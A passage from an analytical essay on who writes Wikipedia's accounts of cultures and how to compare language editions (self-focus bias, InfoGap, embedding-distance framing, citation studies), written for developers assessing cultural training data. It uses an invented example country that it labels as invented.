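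The 25% is probably too high. *Informational Magnetism on Wikipedia* (2015), another post by the Oxford group, reports that sub-Saharan Africa received 10.7 edits from outside for every edit it sent out, while North America received 0.38. If the 10.7 and the 67% come from the same data, only about one edit in six on sub-Saharan Africa was local. *Digging deeper into the localness of participation in Sub-Saharan African Wikipedia content* adds that five countries with unusually high local shares, including Zimbabwe, raise the regional average.

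Language explains part of the pattern. *Map Of The Day* (Pollock, 2013) reports Graham's finding that 85% of English Wikipedia edits to articles about the United States came from within the country. The local share was 68% for the Philippines and 65% for India. English is an official language in all three, in practice or in law, but it is also an official language in Nigeria, where the local share was low.

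In *Barriers to the Localness of Volunteered Geographic Information* (2015), Sen, Ford and colleagues studied both Wikipedia's editors and the sources they cited, using a program that identifies the home countries of online publishers. They found less local content where people are poorer and the local press is weaker. When a text is in a language that isn't native to the place it describes, such as an English article on the culture of Greece or Korea, both its authors and the publishers of its sources tend to be outsiders.

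Several things limit what a developer can learn from this research. The Oxford data stop in early 2013, and internet access in Africa has grown a great deal since then. The articles are about places, such as railway stations, and few of them cover customs such as weddings. Edits also vary in size, from a single comma to a whole chapter.

Even an editor's location is uncertain. Wikipedia long published the IP addresses of people who edited without an account, and these addresses usually reveal the country and often the town. *Mapping Wikipedia*, by the artist Michael Mandiberg, used 43 million of them from the history of English Wikipedia to map where edits came from, but it could not include the 8.6 million editors with usernames. *Multilinguals and Wikipedia Editing* (Hale, 2013) found that people without accounts made only 28% of substantial edits to the larger editions in the summer of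 2013.

Even a correct location is weak evidence that an editor belongs to a culture. Sorting editors by location would count a British engineer in Nairobi as local to Kenya but not a Kenyan nurse in London. Hale mentions an estimate that a quarter of edits to the Arabic and Persian editions probably came from North America. Many of those editors were presumably migrants or their children.

Local editors also don't speak for everyone around them. Most edits about Australia's region, Oceania, come from within it, but wikihistories' *How Australian places are represented on Wikipedia* found that educated, technically skilled white men dominate the editing of articles on Australian places. Some edit out of pride in a town, and others out of shame or defensiveness about the country's colonial history. An article written entirely by Australians could still be an outsider's account to an Aboriginal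 reader.

### Checking who wrote one article

We can't tell from these figures who wrote "Culture of Greece". Suppose an article has five main authors, drawn at random from a pool in which 14% are women. The probability that none of the five is a woman is 0.86^5, or 47%, so articles with and without a woman among their main authors would be about equally common. Authors also aren't drawn at random. People write about what they know or love, so the share of Greeks may be far higher among editors of "Culture of Greece" than across Wikipedia as a whole.

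Student editors are another reason to look at the page itself. Women made up 58% of participants in Wiki Education's programmes in 2024, and Black participants 14.9%, so these programmes change the overall figures for Wikipedia's editors. Students have worked on an article about the ancestral altars of Benin and started one on contemporary Palestinian art. They had libraries and an instructor to help them, but being Black does not make a student in Ohio an insider on Benin.

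A page's history allows a fairly good check of who edits it. One example is "Culture of Tarvia", a 5,000-word article about the invented country with the tea. The article's figures are all invented too.

The assessor first opens the exact revision that went into the training set or, if she can't, the last one before the data's date. She then counts how much of the surviving text each account wrote. A program compares successive revisions and credits every word to the account that first added it, even if a vandal later deleted it and someone else restored it. XTools, a free website that volunteers maintain, does this for English Wikipedia and several other editions. Counting edits would be easier but much less informative, because approved bots, programs that fix links and undo vandalism, make nearly 40% of them (Seets, Lieb and Smith, 2026, in *Wikipedia at 25*).

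Next she reads the authors' user pages, where many editors say something about themselves. Some display a standard box listing the languages they know and their level in each, from basic to native.

| Account | Edits | Surviving words | What the user page or log reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 2,100 (42%) | Native English, basic Tarvian, lives in Leeds |
| B | 210 | 900 (18%) | Native Tarvian, advanced English |
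| C | 3 | 750 (15%) | Nothing |
| D, no account | 1 | 350 (7%) | IP address in the Tarvian capital |
| About 400 others and some bots | 1,172 | 900 (18%) | Mostly nothing |

B made the most edits, but A wrote more than twice as many of the surviving words. If everyone told the truth, native Tarvians wrote at least 18% of those words, which is B's share, and at most 58%, if C, D and all the others are Tarvian too. The range is wide, but the dataset's documentation should report it instead of using a label like "community-written".

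Surviving text doesn't count deletions, however. B may have spent those 210 edits removing bad paragraphs, in which case 18% understates B's influence on the article. The assessor can find out by reading the deletions and the article's talk page, where editors argue over changes. These arguments can be the best evidence. A developer will want to know, for example, if three Tarvians objected to the paragraph on marriage and A put it back each time.

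C's three large edits also need a closer look, because someone who adds 750 words in three edits may have copied them from another Wikipedia article or translated them from another language edition. Under Wikipedia's rules, editors should say so in the short note attached to the edit. If C copied or translated the text, the original authors are listed in the other page's edit history.

The assessor then checks where the article's sources were published. Suppose the article has 60 references, of which 36 lead to British or American publishers, 15 to Tarvian ones and 9 to pages that no longer exist. The Tarvian references make up a quarter of the total, but they may all concern football and cinema, while the paragraphs on family and hospitality rely on two handbooks for foreign business travellers. The assessor should therefore repeat the whole count for the passages that will teach the model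 how to behave. The publisher's country is also a rough guide, since a Tarvian anthropologist may publish with a press in Oxford.

However long she looks, she won't learn most authors' age, sex, religion or class, or which village or suburb they have in mind when they write "Tarvians". Nobody verifies user pages, so A may have Tarvian parents and B may never have been there. One person can also run several accounts. Since late 2025, English Wikipedia has hidden the IP addresses of new edits made without an account, so future editors like D will reveal even less about themselves.

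She should not try to identify editors by comparing writing styles or searching for their usernames elsewhere. Wikipedia forbids publishing an editor's identity. Pseudonyms protect editors, and for some cultures the insiders with the most to say need that protection most. In 2022 the police in Belarus arrested Mark Bernstein, a prominent editor of the Russian edition, after his name became public.

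### When the local-language edition is no better

If outsiders wrote the English article, a reader can check the edition in the people's own language, but at least three times the language of a page has been a badly wrong guide to who wrote it. Hale's month of data gives some support to the presumption that Tarvians write the pages in Tarvian, because it shows that insiders rarely correct the English ones. Of the registered editors active on English Wikipedia, 18% did most of their editing in another language, but they made only 3% of its edits.

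About 1.5 million people told Scotland's 2011 census that they could speak Scots, a close relative of English. In August 2020 a Reddit user pointed out that someone who could not speak Scots had written more than 20,000 articles on Scots Wikipedia, a large part of the edition. He was a teenager from North Carolina who had started at twelve and had become an administrator, who can block other editors and delete pages. As the *Guardian* and other newspapers reported, much of his Scots was English with altered spellings and words from an online dictionary. He seems to have meant well. With so few Scots speakers reading or editing the site, nobody had stopped him for seven years.

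A simple count of articles per account would have revealed the problem at any time, and it takes no knowledge of Scots.

From about 2011 to 2020, a small group of Croatian-speaking administrators controlled Croatian Wikipedia and used it to promote far-right views, partly by playing down the crimes of the Ustasha, the fascist movement that ruled Croatia during the Second World War. They reverted and blocked editors who objected. The problem was publicly known by 2013, when the Croatian education minister advised pupils not to use the site. An assessment that the Wikimedia Foundation commissioned and published in 2021 concluded that the group had deliberately distorted articles.

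Checking only the editors' nationality would not have flagged these articles, because the administrators were insiders who had shut other insiders out. In *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community*, Zarine Kharazian, Kate Starbird and Benjamin Mako Hill compare Croatian Wikipedia with Serbian Wikipedia, which is about as large and resisted similar pressure. They attribute the difference partly to Croatian Wikipedia's reliance on personal ties over formal rules, and to how hard it was early on for new people to gain administrative powers.

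Administrators matter particularly for accounts of a culture because Miquel and colleagues found that they give more of their attention to local content than ordinary registered editors do. *Wikipedia Community Health Dashboards* (Denina, Aliprandi and colleagues, 2026) provides monthly charts, computed from the edit logs, that a developer can use to check how any edition replenishes its administrators. On German Wikipedia, 142 of the 168 grants of administrator rights in the chart went to people who had joined by 2010. An assessor can see from this whose judgment has prevailed there for a long time, but an ageing group of administrators is not evidence of capture, and nobody has accused the German edition of it. To find a case like the Croatian one, she would have to read block logs and talk pages, or ask people who had left.

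When Kenneth Wehr, a German who had taught himself Greenlandic, took over running the Greenlandic Wikipedia, he found that people who didn't speak the language had produced nearly all of its roughly 1,500 articles. Many had pasted in the output of machine translators, which handle Greenlandic very poorly. One article gave Canada a population of 41. Wehr deleted most of the edition, and after more such text appeared, he asked for the edition to be closed. The committee that oversees Wikipedia's languages agreed in September 2025, as *MIT Technology Review* reported that month. Volunteers on four African-language editions told the magazine that between 40% and 60% of the articles in their editions were uncorrected machine translations.

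A translated page gives a developer the content of the English article, possibly with language errors, so it adds no local voice even when every sentence is correct. Its mistakes can also spread to later translated articles, because small languages have little other text online and translation programs learn from their Wikipedia editions.

A Wikipedia edition can have many articles and still have few people writing them. Cebuano, a language of the southern Philippines, has the second-largest Wikipedia, with 6.1 million articles at the start of 2025, but relatively few active editors. Lsjbot, a program by the Swedish linguist Sverker Johansson, generated most of those articles from databases of species and places. They are very different from the Greenlandic articles, because Johansson declared what he was doing and the facts come from real databases. Even so, the number of articles is not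 a sign of a thriving Cebuano account of the world.

Machine-written text has become harder to recognise since then. Wikimedia Research's *Research Report N° 13* (2025) explains that bots have traditionally worked under accounts that other editors could trace to a known person. Language models make this arrangement harder to maintain, because an editor can paste a fluent paragraph from a chatbot under an ordinary username, and it will appear in the log as the editor's own work. C in the Tarvian table could be such a case.

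An assessor can check in a few ways whether an article was translated or written by a machine. Wikipedia's translation tool leaves a tag in the page history. A local-language article that follows the English one paragraph by paragraph is probably a translation. A revision from before late 2022, when ChatGPT came out, will contain little chatbot text, though it may well contain machine translation and will be out of date on anything that has changed since. The best test is to have two or three native speakers read the page, and the Scots and Greenlandic pages would have failed it.

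### Why the grandmother's reason stays out

Suppose a Tarvian who grew up with the custom wants to add to the article what her grandmother told her, that guests refuse the first glass in case the host is short of tea. Another editor will probably remove it. English Wikipedia requires that readers be able to check any disputed claim against a reliable published source, and it bans original research, which includes an editor's own memories and interviews. Other editions set their own rules, which are mostly similar.

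Wikipedia editors can't add a claim until somebody has published it. If the only books on Tarvian manners are by foreigners, a Tarvian editor has to cite foreigners about her own family's habits. So an American editor didn't necessarily write the passages in Wikipedia's "Arab culture" article that rely on an American's handbook.

Wikipedia's requirement to cite published sources does not affect everyone in a culture equally. Published sources have historically left out women's perspectives, so women who edit find it harder to add material that will stay, according to a Georgetown University (2025) account of an event for new editors. Much the same must apply to villagers, the poor and anyone whose language has few books. Recruiting more of them as editors will help less than expected as long as they have nothing to cite.

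In 2011 the Indian writer Achal Prabhala and colleagues tried a way around this with a project called *People are Knowledge*. They recorded people in India and South Africa explaining things that no book described well, such as children's games. They put the recordings online and cited them in articles in Malayalam, Hindi and Sepedi, a South African language. Anyone who doubted a sentence could listen to its source. Some Wikipedia editors objected that an interview by an editor is still original research, since nobody independent has judged whether the speaker is right or typical.

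The critics have a serious case, because Wikipedia's editors use pseudonyms. A newspaper can print a reporter's first-hand observations because it knows who she is and can fire her. Wikipedia's editors don't know one another and can't tell a Tarvian granddaughter from a teenager in North Carolina, so they rely on published sources instead of trusting each other. The rule requiring those sources also protects the people described, because without it any outsider could make up a Tarvian custom and claim to have heard it from a grandmother.

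It works only where somebody enforces it, and on Croatian Wikipedia the people responsible for enforcing it were the problem. It also guards against invention much better than against one-sided sources, because a handbook written by a foreigner passes the test whatever it leaves out.

Recordings partly serve the rule's purpose, because a reader can check what the speaker said, but they don't show how many other Tarvians would say the same. A recording of one grandmother is good evidence for "some Tarvians explain the custom this way" but poor evidence for "Tarvians refuse the first glass because hosts may be short of tea". An encyclopedia could accept the first kind of sentence and lose little reliability. Until more editions accept such sentences, or archives and local publishers publish more oral history that editors can cite, a training set built on Wikipedia will contain the customs that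 someone has already put into print.

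## Comparing what different language editions say

An assessor who can't find out who wrote an account can still compare it with another account of the same subject to see what it leaves out. Wikipedia suits this well because its editors mostly write each language edition separately and link its articles to their counterparts in other languages. Researchers have compared editions by computer for almost two decades. Some count the topics each edition covers, and others compare matching articles' facts, descriptions of their subject, or sources. Two articles can look alike by one method and very different by another.

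### Topics that only one edition covers

Editors of a language edition tend to cover the places, people and customs of that language's speakers more fully than those of others. Hecht and Gergle (2009) named this self-focus bias in *Measuring Self-Focus Bias in Community-Maintained Knowledge Repositories*. They define it as contributors recording information that seems important and correct to them and many of their fellow contributors, but would not seem so to contributors to a similar work elsewhere.

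Hecht and Gergle counted links to measure how heavily 15 Wikipedia editions focused on places where their own language is spoken. An editor who links the article on the Second World War to the one on Juno Beach has judged the beach relevant to the war, so the places with the most links are the ones an edition's editors find most relevant to everything else. Using editions from the autumn of 2008, they added up the links to all articles about places in each country. For each edition, they then divided the total for the most-linked country where its language is widely spoken by the total for the most-linked country where it isn't. In the English edition, places in the United States attracted 1,366,261 links and places in France 189,698, a ratio of 7.2.

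The ratio was above 1 in twelve of the 15 editions. It was 6.4 for Japanese and 2.2 for Finnish, so the Finnish edition had more than twice as many links to Finland, a country of five million people, as to the United States. The exceptions were Dutch, Swedish and Portuguese. Dutch and Swedish editors linked most to the United States, with their own country second. In the Portuguese edition, both Italy and the United States came ahead of Brazil, possibly because of a bot.

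No country in sub-Saharan Africa attracted many links in any of the 15 editions, partly because most of the 15 languages are European and none is African. Self-focus does little harm to a people with a large edition of its own, but other peoples depend on coverage by outsiders, who write mainly about themselves.

A year later, Hecht and Gergle (2010), in *The Tower of Babel Meets Web 2.0*, compared the topics covered by the 25 largest editions. Their program grouped articles by following the links between counterparts in different languages. If a Korean article linked to an English one and the English one to a Slovak one, all three counted as the same topic. More than 74% of topics had an article in only one edition, and 0.12% had one in all 25. Bilingual checkers looked for counterparts that the program had missed and found them for 2% to 8% of the articles they checked. Even on the assumption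 most favourable to overlap between editions, 68% of topics would still belong to a single edition.

In 2009 the English edition had three times as many articles as the German edition but covered only 51% of the German edition's topics, although people often assume that it contains whatever the others do. Its highest coverage of any other edition was 75%, for Hebrew. The main shopping street of Münster had an article only in German, and the Lansing Lugnuts, a minor-league baseball team, had one only in English. All these editions have grown a great deal since, so the percentages are out of date.

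In 2018 Marc Miquel-Ribé and David Laniado extended this kind of work to culture-related articles in 40 editions. *The Rashomon Wikipedia* (Creanga, Dinu and Dinu, 2026) summarises the result as a persistent "culture gap" in which editions share surprisingly little knowledge.

Keeping only the topics that every edition covers, the obvious way to get comparable data on several cultures, removes nearly everything local and with it much of the reason for collecting cultural data. The topics in all 25 editions included Auguste Rodin, Britney Spears, Chelsea Football Club, the Turing machine and milk.

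Editors in different languages divide subjects differently, so a missing article isn't always a gap in coverage. The Norwegian edition once had an article on the office of Manhattan's district attorney that seemed to have no English counterpart, but English editors had covered the subject in articles on the man who held the office and on what district attorneys do.

### Self-description and description by others

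Even when two editions cover the same topic, their articles may have little in common. Hecht and Gergle compared the links inside matching articles, treating the linked topics as a rough summary of the content. Suppose the Tarvian edition's article on Tarvian cooking links to 40 topics, the English one links to 60, and 20 of these are the same. Hecht and Gergle would divide 20 by 40, the length of the shorter list, and report an overlap of 50%. The average overlap was 41% across 217,000 pairs of articles on topics that every edition covered.

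Some of the difference is cultural. The Spanish article on psychology had a section on Latin America's contribution, which the German one lacked. Some of the difference comes only from editors' linking habits. The German article also discussed biology, but its editors had not linked the word.

Laufer, Flöck and colleagues (2014), in *Mining cross-cultural relations from Wikipedia*, applied the idea to food, a topic much closer to the subject matter of alignment data. They collected articles on 31 European cuisines from 27 editions and treated each people's own edition as its description of itself. They then measured how far the other editions' articles overlapped with that self-description by dividing the number of shared links by the number of distinct links across both articles. For the Tarvian example, this gives 20/80, or 25%. The two measures produce very different figures for the same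 pair of articles, so an assessor should check the formulas before comparing percentages from different studies.

Editions agreed most on famous cuisines such as French and Italian. For Bulgarian cuisine, even the two most similar articles overlapped by only about 8%. The description of a little-known food culture therefore depends almost entirely on the edition, and a second outsider's article does little to confirm the first.

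Turkish cuisine was an exception, with fairly similar descriptions in many languages. Laufer and colleagues suggest that Turkish emigrants had made it familiar across Europe. Their figures for all the countries give this some support. The match between one people's article and another's self-description correlated at 0.36 with migration between the two countries, and at only 0.18 with the similarity of their values in a large European survey. Neither correlation is strong, but this is some evidence that outsiders describe a culture more as its members do when those members are their neighbours.

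Self-focus appeared here too. On a scale from −1 to +1, where zero means that a people gives its own cuisine no special attention, the average was +0.12 for links in articles and +0.24 for page views. Readers were more interested in their own food than editors were, which suggests that editors make some effort to cover other people's.

Laufer and colleagues call a high overlap with the home edition "cultural understanding". That makes the home edition the standard, which it may not deserve to be. They use the German edition as the self-description of both Germany and Austria, and the English edition as that of the British, the English and the Irish. The Irish might reasonably object that outsiders wrote their supposed self-description.

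### Matching articles fact by fact

Links are a crude summary of an article, since a link to "tea" could appear in almost any statement about tea. *Locating Information Gaps and Narrative Inconsistencies Across Languages* (Samir, Park and colleagues, 2024) introduces InfoGap, a method that compares individual statements.

Suppose the Tarvian article has a paragraph explaining that guests refuse the first glass of tea, that this spares a host who has run short, and that nobody does it in cafés. The English article has one sentence, which says that hospitality is central to Tarvian culture and that guests traditionally decline the first offer.

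InfoGap first uses GPT-4 to break each paragraph into individual facts, three for the Tarvian paragraph and two for the English sentence.

Next, InfoGap looks for likely matches. A program called LaBSE turns each fact into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists even in different languages. InfoGap pairs up paragraphs that resemble each other, then searches only within those pairs. A general sentence like "Tarvians are hospitable" would come out close to almost any fact about Tarvian manners, so InfoGap subtracts a measure of how close such a sentence generally is to unrelated facts. It keeps the two best candidates for each fact.

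To verify the candidates, GPT-4 receives the Tarvian fact, the two English candidates and, for context, the two facts before each. It then decides whether the English ones convey the same information. Here it should accept the refusal and reject the other two. The English article therefore contains one of the three Tarvian facts (33%), while the Tarvian article contains one of the two English facts (50%). Separate figures for each direction are useful because an assessor usually wants to know what one particular article lacks.

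InfoGap's verification step can overlook a missing reason for a custom, because it accepts a partial match if only peripheral information is missing. If GPT-4 had left the refusal and its reason together as one fact, it might have treated the reason as peripheral and reported no gap. An assessor who cares about reasons should read the list of facts before trusting the percentages.

Samir and colleagues checked InfoGap's results against human judgments of 80 facts for each pair of languages. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.78 and 0.90, depending on the languages and the direction. That is accurate enough for averages over thousands of articles, but it leaves quite a few errors in any single article.

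They then ran a cheaper version on 2,700 biographies in English, French and Russian. The table gives the median share of facts in one language's article that also appear in the other's, first for everyone and then for people of French or Russian nationality.

| Facts compared | All biographies | French or Russian people only |
|---|---|---|
| English facts found in the French article | 35% | 52% |
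| French facts found in the English article | 55% | 29% |
| English facts found in the Russian article | 23% | 29% |
| Russian facts found in the English article | 66% | 44% |

For a typical biography, the English article contains about half to two thirds of what the other editions' articles do. When the subject is French, it contains only 29% of the French article's facts. The English edition therefore omits the most about the people French editors know best. Nobody has run InfoGap on a large set of articles about customs, but there is no obvious reason why the English edition would cover customs better.

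The biographies came from a collection that pairs 1,350 LGBT people with similar people who are not LGBT. Samir and colleagues report that Russian articles disproportionately feature negative facts about the LGBT group, but the evidence for this is thinner than for the coverage gaps. Of the negative facts in Russian articles on LGBT people, 51% also appeared in English, compared with 39% for other people. This is consistent with Russian editors selecting negative material from English articles. But in a more direct test of whether negative facts in English were especially likely to reappear in Russian when the subject was LGBT, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Negative facts were also rare in the Russian articles, at 1.4%, compared with 7.7% in the English ones.

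Home editions also have gaps. The French article on Chelsea Manning, the American soldier who leaked military documents, included praise from Ron Paul, an American politician. The longer English article did not. Samir and colleagues suggest that unfavourable American opinion of the leaks may have played a part. Members of a society can be the last to write down what embarrasses or divides them, so an outsider's article may sometimes include facts that an insider's leaves out.

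### Missing, mistaken or merely different

A long list of facts missing from an article needs to be read before it counts as a criticism of the article. In *WikiGap*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a browser extension that shows readers of an English article the facts that InfoGap found only in the French, Russian or Chinese version, each translated and linked to the original sentence. They prepared it for articles on five dishes.

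| Dish | Only in Chinese | Only in French | Only in Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philippine adobo | 84 | 15 | 21 |
| Peking duck | 69 | 23 | 13 |
| Wiener schnitzel | 62 | 20 | 65 |
| Paella | 52 | 62 | 28 |
| Injera | 8 | 14 | 10 |

The English article on adobo lacked 120 facts found in the other editions compared, counting a fact once for each edition it appeared in. None came from an edition in a Philippine language. One participant who tried the extension noticed this and asked what the Tagalog page had on adobo. The comparison also left out German for schnitzel, Spanish for paella and Amharic for injera. It included the dish's home language only for Peking duck. Adding the missing facts would have made the English articles longer and more international, but for the other four dishes it would not have added an account from the people whose dish it is.

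Some claims are also missing from an edition because they are wrong. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the extension retrieved from the French article on Peking duck the claim that the dish became a favourite of Empress Cixi in the 18th century. Cixi was born in 1835, so the date is wrong, and the English article is better without it, whether the French editors made the error or it was introduced later. InfoGap can test whether a claim is present but not whether it is true.

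Twenty-one participants answered quiz questions on one dish with the extension and on another without it. They got 91% right with it and 73% without, and took about 12 minutes instead of 21. Since all the questions came from facts the extension had extracted, these results show that it makes those facts easier to find, but they are little evidence of the facts' value. The interviews may be more informative. Several participants had believed that all editions contained the same information, and a developer could easily make the same assumption.

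Two editions can also differ when both are accurate and suit their readers. For example, a Colombian student might want an article on psychology to include a section on Latin American psychologists, but a Danish reader has little use for one.

Language editions sometimes contradict each other outright, although an older study that Laufer and colleagues cite found no contradictions in the articles it compared. *Factual Inconsistencies in Multilingual Wikipedia Tables* (2025) shows the Chinese, Italian and German editions giving different death rates for climbers on the same seven mountains. Unless the editors were counting different things, at most one of the three figures for each mountain can be right. Settling such contradictions requires a reliable source, while assessing an omission means judging what the reader or the model needs to know.

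### Measuring differences in framing

Two articles can contain the same facts and still leave different impressions. "Guests refuse the first glass out of consideration for the host" and "Guests must perform a ritual refusal before they may drink" both report the Tarvian custom, but a model trained on the second might learn to portray Tarvians as stiff and formal.

Chen (2026), in *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion*, measured such differences in framing across 20 editions. He used LaBSE to convert each sentence in an article's opening section into a vector, or list of numbers, and averaged these to get one vector for the whole section. The raw distance between two articles is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, so it is 0 when the vectors point in the same direction and grows as the angle between them widens.

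Raw distances are misleading because LaBSE handles some pairs of languages much better than others. Chen shows this with 30 topics that should mean much the same everywhere, including chemical elements, small numbers, colours and common animals. For these topics, the average distance was 0.107 between Persian and Indonesian and 0.389 between Hindi and Chinese. The larger distance does not mean that Hindi and Chinese speakers disagree far more about copper or the number four.

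Chen's remedy is to subtract. If *d*(*c*, *i*, *j*) is the raw distance between the articles on concept *c* in languages *i* and *j*, and *b*(*i*, *j*) is the average distance for neutral topics in the same two languages, the calibrated distance is

*e*(*c*, *i*, *j*) = *d*(*c*, *i*, *j*) − *b*(*i*, *j*).

Suppose an assessor compares articles on pilgrimage. The raw distances in this example are invented, and the averages for neutral topics are Chen's.

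| | Persian–Indonesian | Hindi–Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Raw distance | 0.220 | 0.410 |
| Average for neutral topics | 0.107 | 0.389 |
| Calibrated distance | +0.113 | +0.021 |

By raw distance, the Hindi and Chinese articles are almost twice as far apart as the Persian and Indonesian ones. After calibration the order reverses, and the Hindi and Chinese articles differ barely more than two articles on a chemical element would. Even the +0.113 isn't conclusive for one pair of articles, because distances for neutral topics typically vary by about 0.07 around their average, and an occasional neutral topic will score that high too. Averages over many articles are more reliable.

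Chen's own data covered 150 concepts, 30 neutral and 30 each from religion, politics, popular culture, and science and technology. Of the 3,000 possible articles, 2,799 existed and were long enough to use. He repeated the analysis with two other programs like LaBSE. An asterisk marks averages that differ significantly from those for neutral topics.

| Subject | LaBSE | MPNet | CMLM |
|---|---|---|---|
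| Religion | +0.034* | +0.010 | +0.004 |
| Politics | +0.005 | −0.026* | −0.042* |
| Popular culture | −0.009 | −0.019 | −0.041* |
| Science and technology | −0.024* | −0.032* | −0.063* |

With all three programs, articles on religion differ most between language editions and articles on science differ least, so that order is fairly reliable, but the size of the religious effect is not. Religious articles differ significantly more than neutral ones (on colours and animals) only with LaBSE. With the other two programs, the excess could easily be chance.

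Individual concepts can also differ a lot from their topic's average. Under LaBSE, politics averages near zero because editions describe some of its concepts very similarly, such as democracy (−0.068), and others very differently, such as censorship (+0.108). Sacrifice had the highest score, at +0.115. When Chen repeatedly redrew the sample of languages, sacrifice and censorship stayed among the ten most divergent concepts in 99% of the draws, while pilgrimage made the list in fewer than half.

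The similarity between the articles on democracy tells us something about encyclopedias but very little about public opinion in twenty language communities. Editors may all begin with ancient Athens and the same textbook features. A high score is also ambiguous. Chen points out that it can mean either that two editions contradict each other or that they emphasize different but compatible aspects of a subject. He did not compare his scores with human readers' judgments.

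A language edition may also not represent the people a developer has in mind. On religion, the Chinese edition was one of the closest to the others. But the Chinese government blocks Wikipedia, so its Chinese-language editors mostly live in Taiwan, Hong Kong and overseas, and we can't learn from their articles how people in Shanghai would describe a temple. The method also can't assess customs that only one edition covers, because it needs a matching article for comparison. It suits a developer who has hundreds of articles on common subjects and must decide which ones bilingual readers should check first. Religion and censorship would be sensible places to start.

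### Articles that cite different sources

Editors who write in different languages usually read different books. Creanga and colleagues studied this using articles on the Battle of Posada (1330), in which the principality of Wallachia, now part of Romania, defeated a Hungarian army. They collected 119 citations from the Romanian, Hungarian and English articles as they stood in February 2026. Only two sources appeared in more than one edition.

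A language model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, then classified each citation by the version of the story it supported, based on the surrounding text. Citations supporting a heroic defence counted as pro-Romanian, and those supporting a treacherous trap counted as pro-Hungarian.

| Edition | Pro-Romanian | Pro-Hungarian | Neutral or contested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romanian | 91% | 2% | 7% |
| Hungarian | 23% | 25% | 52% |
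| English | 32% | 0% | 68% |

Judging by the percentages, the Romanian article has about 45 citations, the Hungarian 52 and the English 22, so the sample is small and covers only one battle. Two people checked a large part of the model's classifications, and their agreement with it was high. But they and the model read only the same snippets, not the cited books. The 91% therefore describes how Romanian editors use their sources. An editor may have taken one stirring sentence from a historian's balanced chapter.

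The result is also a reason not to use the English article to judge between the Romanian and Hungarian ones. Nearly a third of its citations leaned towards the Romanian story and none towards the Hungarian one. A balanced set of citations doesn't make the Hungarian article correct, and the Romanian article could still give the better account of who attacked whom, and where.

Creanga and colleagues acknowledge that language explains part of the gap, since Romanian editors naturally cite historians who write in Romanian. But readers of the two articles still get entirely different evidence. A program that looks for loaded words would miss this difference if every sentence in both articles were calm and well sourced.

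Accounts of contested events also change over time. In 1940 the Soviet Union took Bessarabia from Romania. Creanga and colleagues had a model score versions of the Russian article on this event from 2005 to 2024. Soviet deportations were almost absent for most of that period and received only slight coverage in the 2024 version. Creanga and colleagues speculate that Russian editors became more critical of Soviet expansion after the invasion of Ukraine, but they say this needs more research. An assessor comparing two editions should at least use revisions from the same date, since otherwise she may mistake a change over time for a difference between peoples.

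### Keeping a disagreement in the text

A developer who finds two conflicting accounts has to decide what to put in the training set. Creanga and colleagues tested whether a language model could combine such accounts fairly. They extracted conflicting claims from the Romanian and Turkish articles on the Night Attack of 1462, when Vlad the Impaler raided the camp of the Ottoman sultan Mehmed II. A model then summarised the claims under four prompts, and a second model scored the summaries from 0 to 1.

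| Prompt | Neutrality | Disagreement preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise the sources | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Write a diplomatic report acceptable to both sides | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Write as a peer-reviewed historian | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Preserve the conflict and attribute each claim | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Under the plain prompt, the model tended to settle the dispute by adopting one side's version, for instance on whether the attack succeeded. This is a danger for training data because a developer who asks a model to combine several articles into one description will probably use a similar prompt.

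The perfect score for the last prompt is less impressive. Creanga and colleagues define a neutral summary as one that reports the conflict and attributes each claim without taking sides, which is almost exactly what that prompt asks for. The test covers a single event, and a language model did the scoring. The diplomat and the historian scored nearly as well, so most of the improvement came from asking for something more careful than a summary.

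Attribution has a drawback too. If one source gives 15,000 dead and another 1,500, a summary should report both figures instead of averaging them, but they are not equally likely to be right. Creanga and colleagues distinguish such factual contradictions from differences of interpretation, such as whether a war was justified. In the Tarvian case, a summary could read, "The Tarvian article explains the refusal as consideration for the host, while the English article calls it a ritual." This would keep both accounts and their origins, so the next person to work on the data could check either one.

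### Editions that agree because of copying

Language editions that agree are not always independent sources, because a few people can create articles on the same topic in many of them. *In Search of the Ur-Wikipedia* (Warncke-Wang, Uduwage and colleagues, 2012) looked for topics that nearly every edition covers and found that the article in the most languages was about the True Jesus Church, a fairly small Christian denomination founded in China. It existed in 254 of the 283 editions, more than the articles on the United States and Russia. Users who were probably in New Zealand had created 97 of these articles. One other user had started 79 more and asked people to help translate them, often from English.

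Ordinary translation has the same effect on a larger scale, and most of it starts from English. By 2012, editors of the French edition had labelled 40,280 articles as translations, 29,517 of them from English. Italian editors had labelled 34,689, of which 29,271 came from English. Many translators don't use the label, and Danish editors had never used theirs, so the true numbers were certainly higher.

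Suppose that six editions state that Tarvians refuse the first glass. If the German, French, Polish and Italian editors translated the English article, the assessor has two accounts, the English and the Tarvian. If the Tarvian editors translated it too, she has only one, and someone in Leeds may have written most of it. Editors who don't copy each other can also write the same sentence if they all rely on the same foreign handbook.

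Comparing sources helps her tell these cases apart. The Romanian and Hungarian articles on Posada share almost no sources, and their editors come from opposing traditions. When the two articles agree on a date or a commander's name, their agreement is far stronger evidence than agreement among 254 articles on the True Jesus Church.

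## Testing whether the source of an account changes the model

Two accounts of a culture can differ in their facts, sources and framing, but these differences matter to a developer only if they change what a model does. The direct way to test this is to train one copy of a model on insiders' accounts and another on outsiders' accounts of the same customs, then compare the results. None of the studies described here does that. Adilazuarda and colleagues come closest with their ten adapters, but they vary the kind of text rather than its author. Studies of finished models give some evidence of whose facts and priorities those models reproduce.

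### Ten adapters on ten tests

Adilazuarda and colleagues used three small models already trained to follow instructions (Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5), each with seven to nine billion parameters. For each model, they trained ten adapters on each of six types of data: survey answers, Wikipedia text, NormAd scenarios, and three combinations of these.

They then ran each adapter on the tests for all ten cultures. The tests contain 68,607 texts from 59 datasets, mostly social media posts and comments that people had labelled as offensive, hateful or harmless. The F1 score runs from 0 to 100 and is high when a model finds most of the offensive posts and flags few harmless ones. They also used MMLU, a set of exam questions on subjects like mathematics and biology, to check whether cultural training damages general knowledge.

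What counts as an insult varies between cultures, but these datasets only indirectly test the effect of training on text about table manners and national literature. Some test only whether a model can identify spam. Three of the six datasets in the Korean test were originally collections of English posts, so an adapter can do well on them without having learned anything about Korea.

### What the distinctiveness score measures

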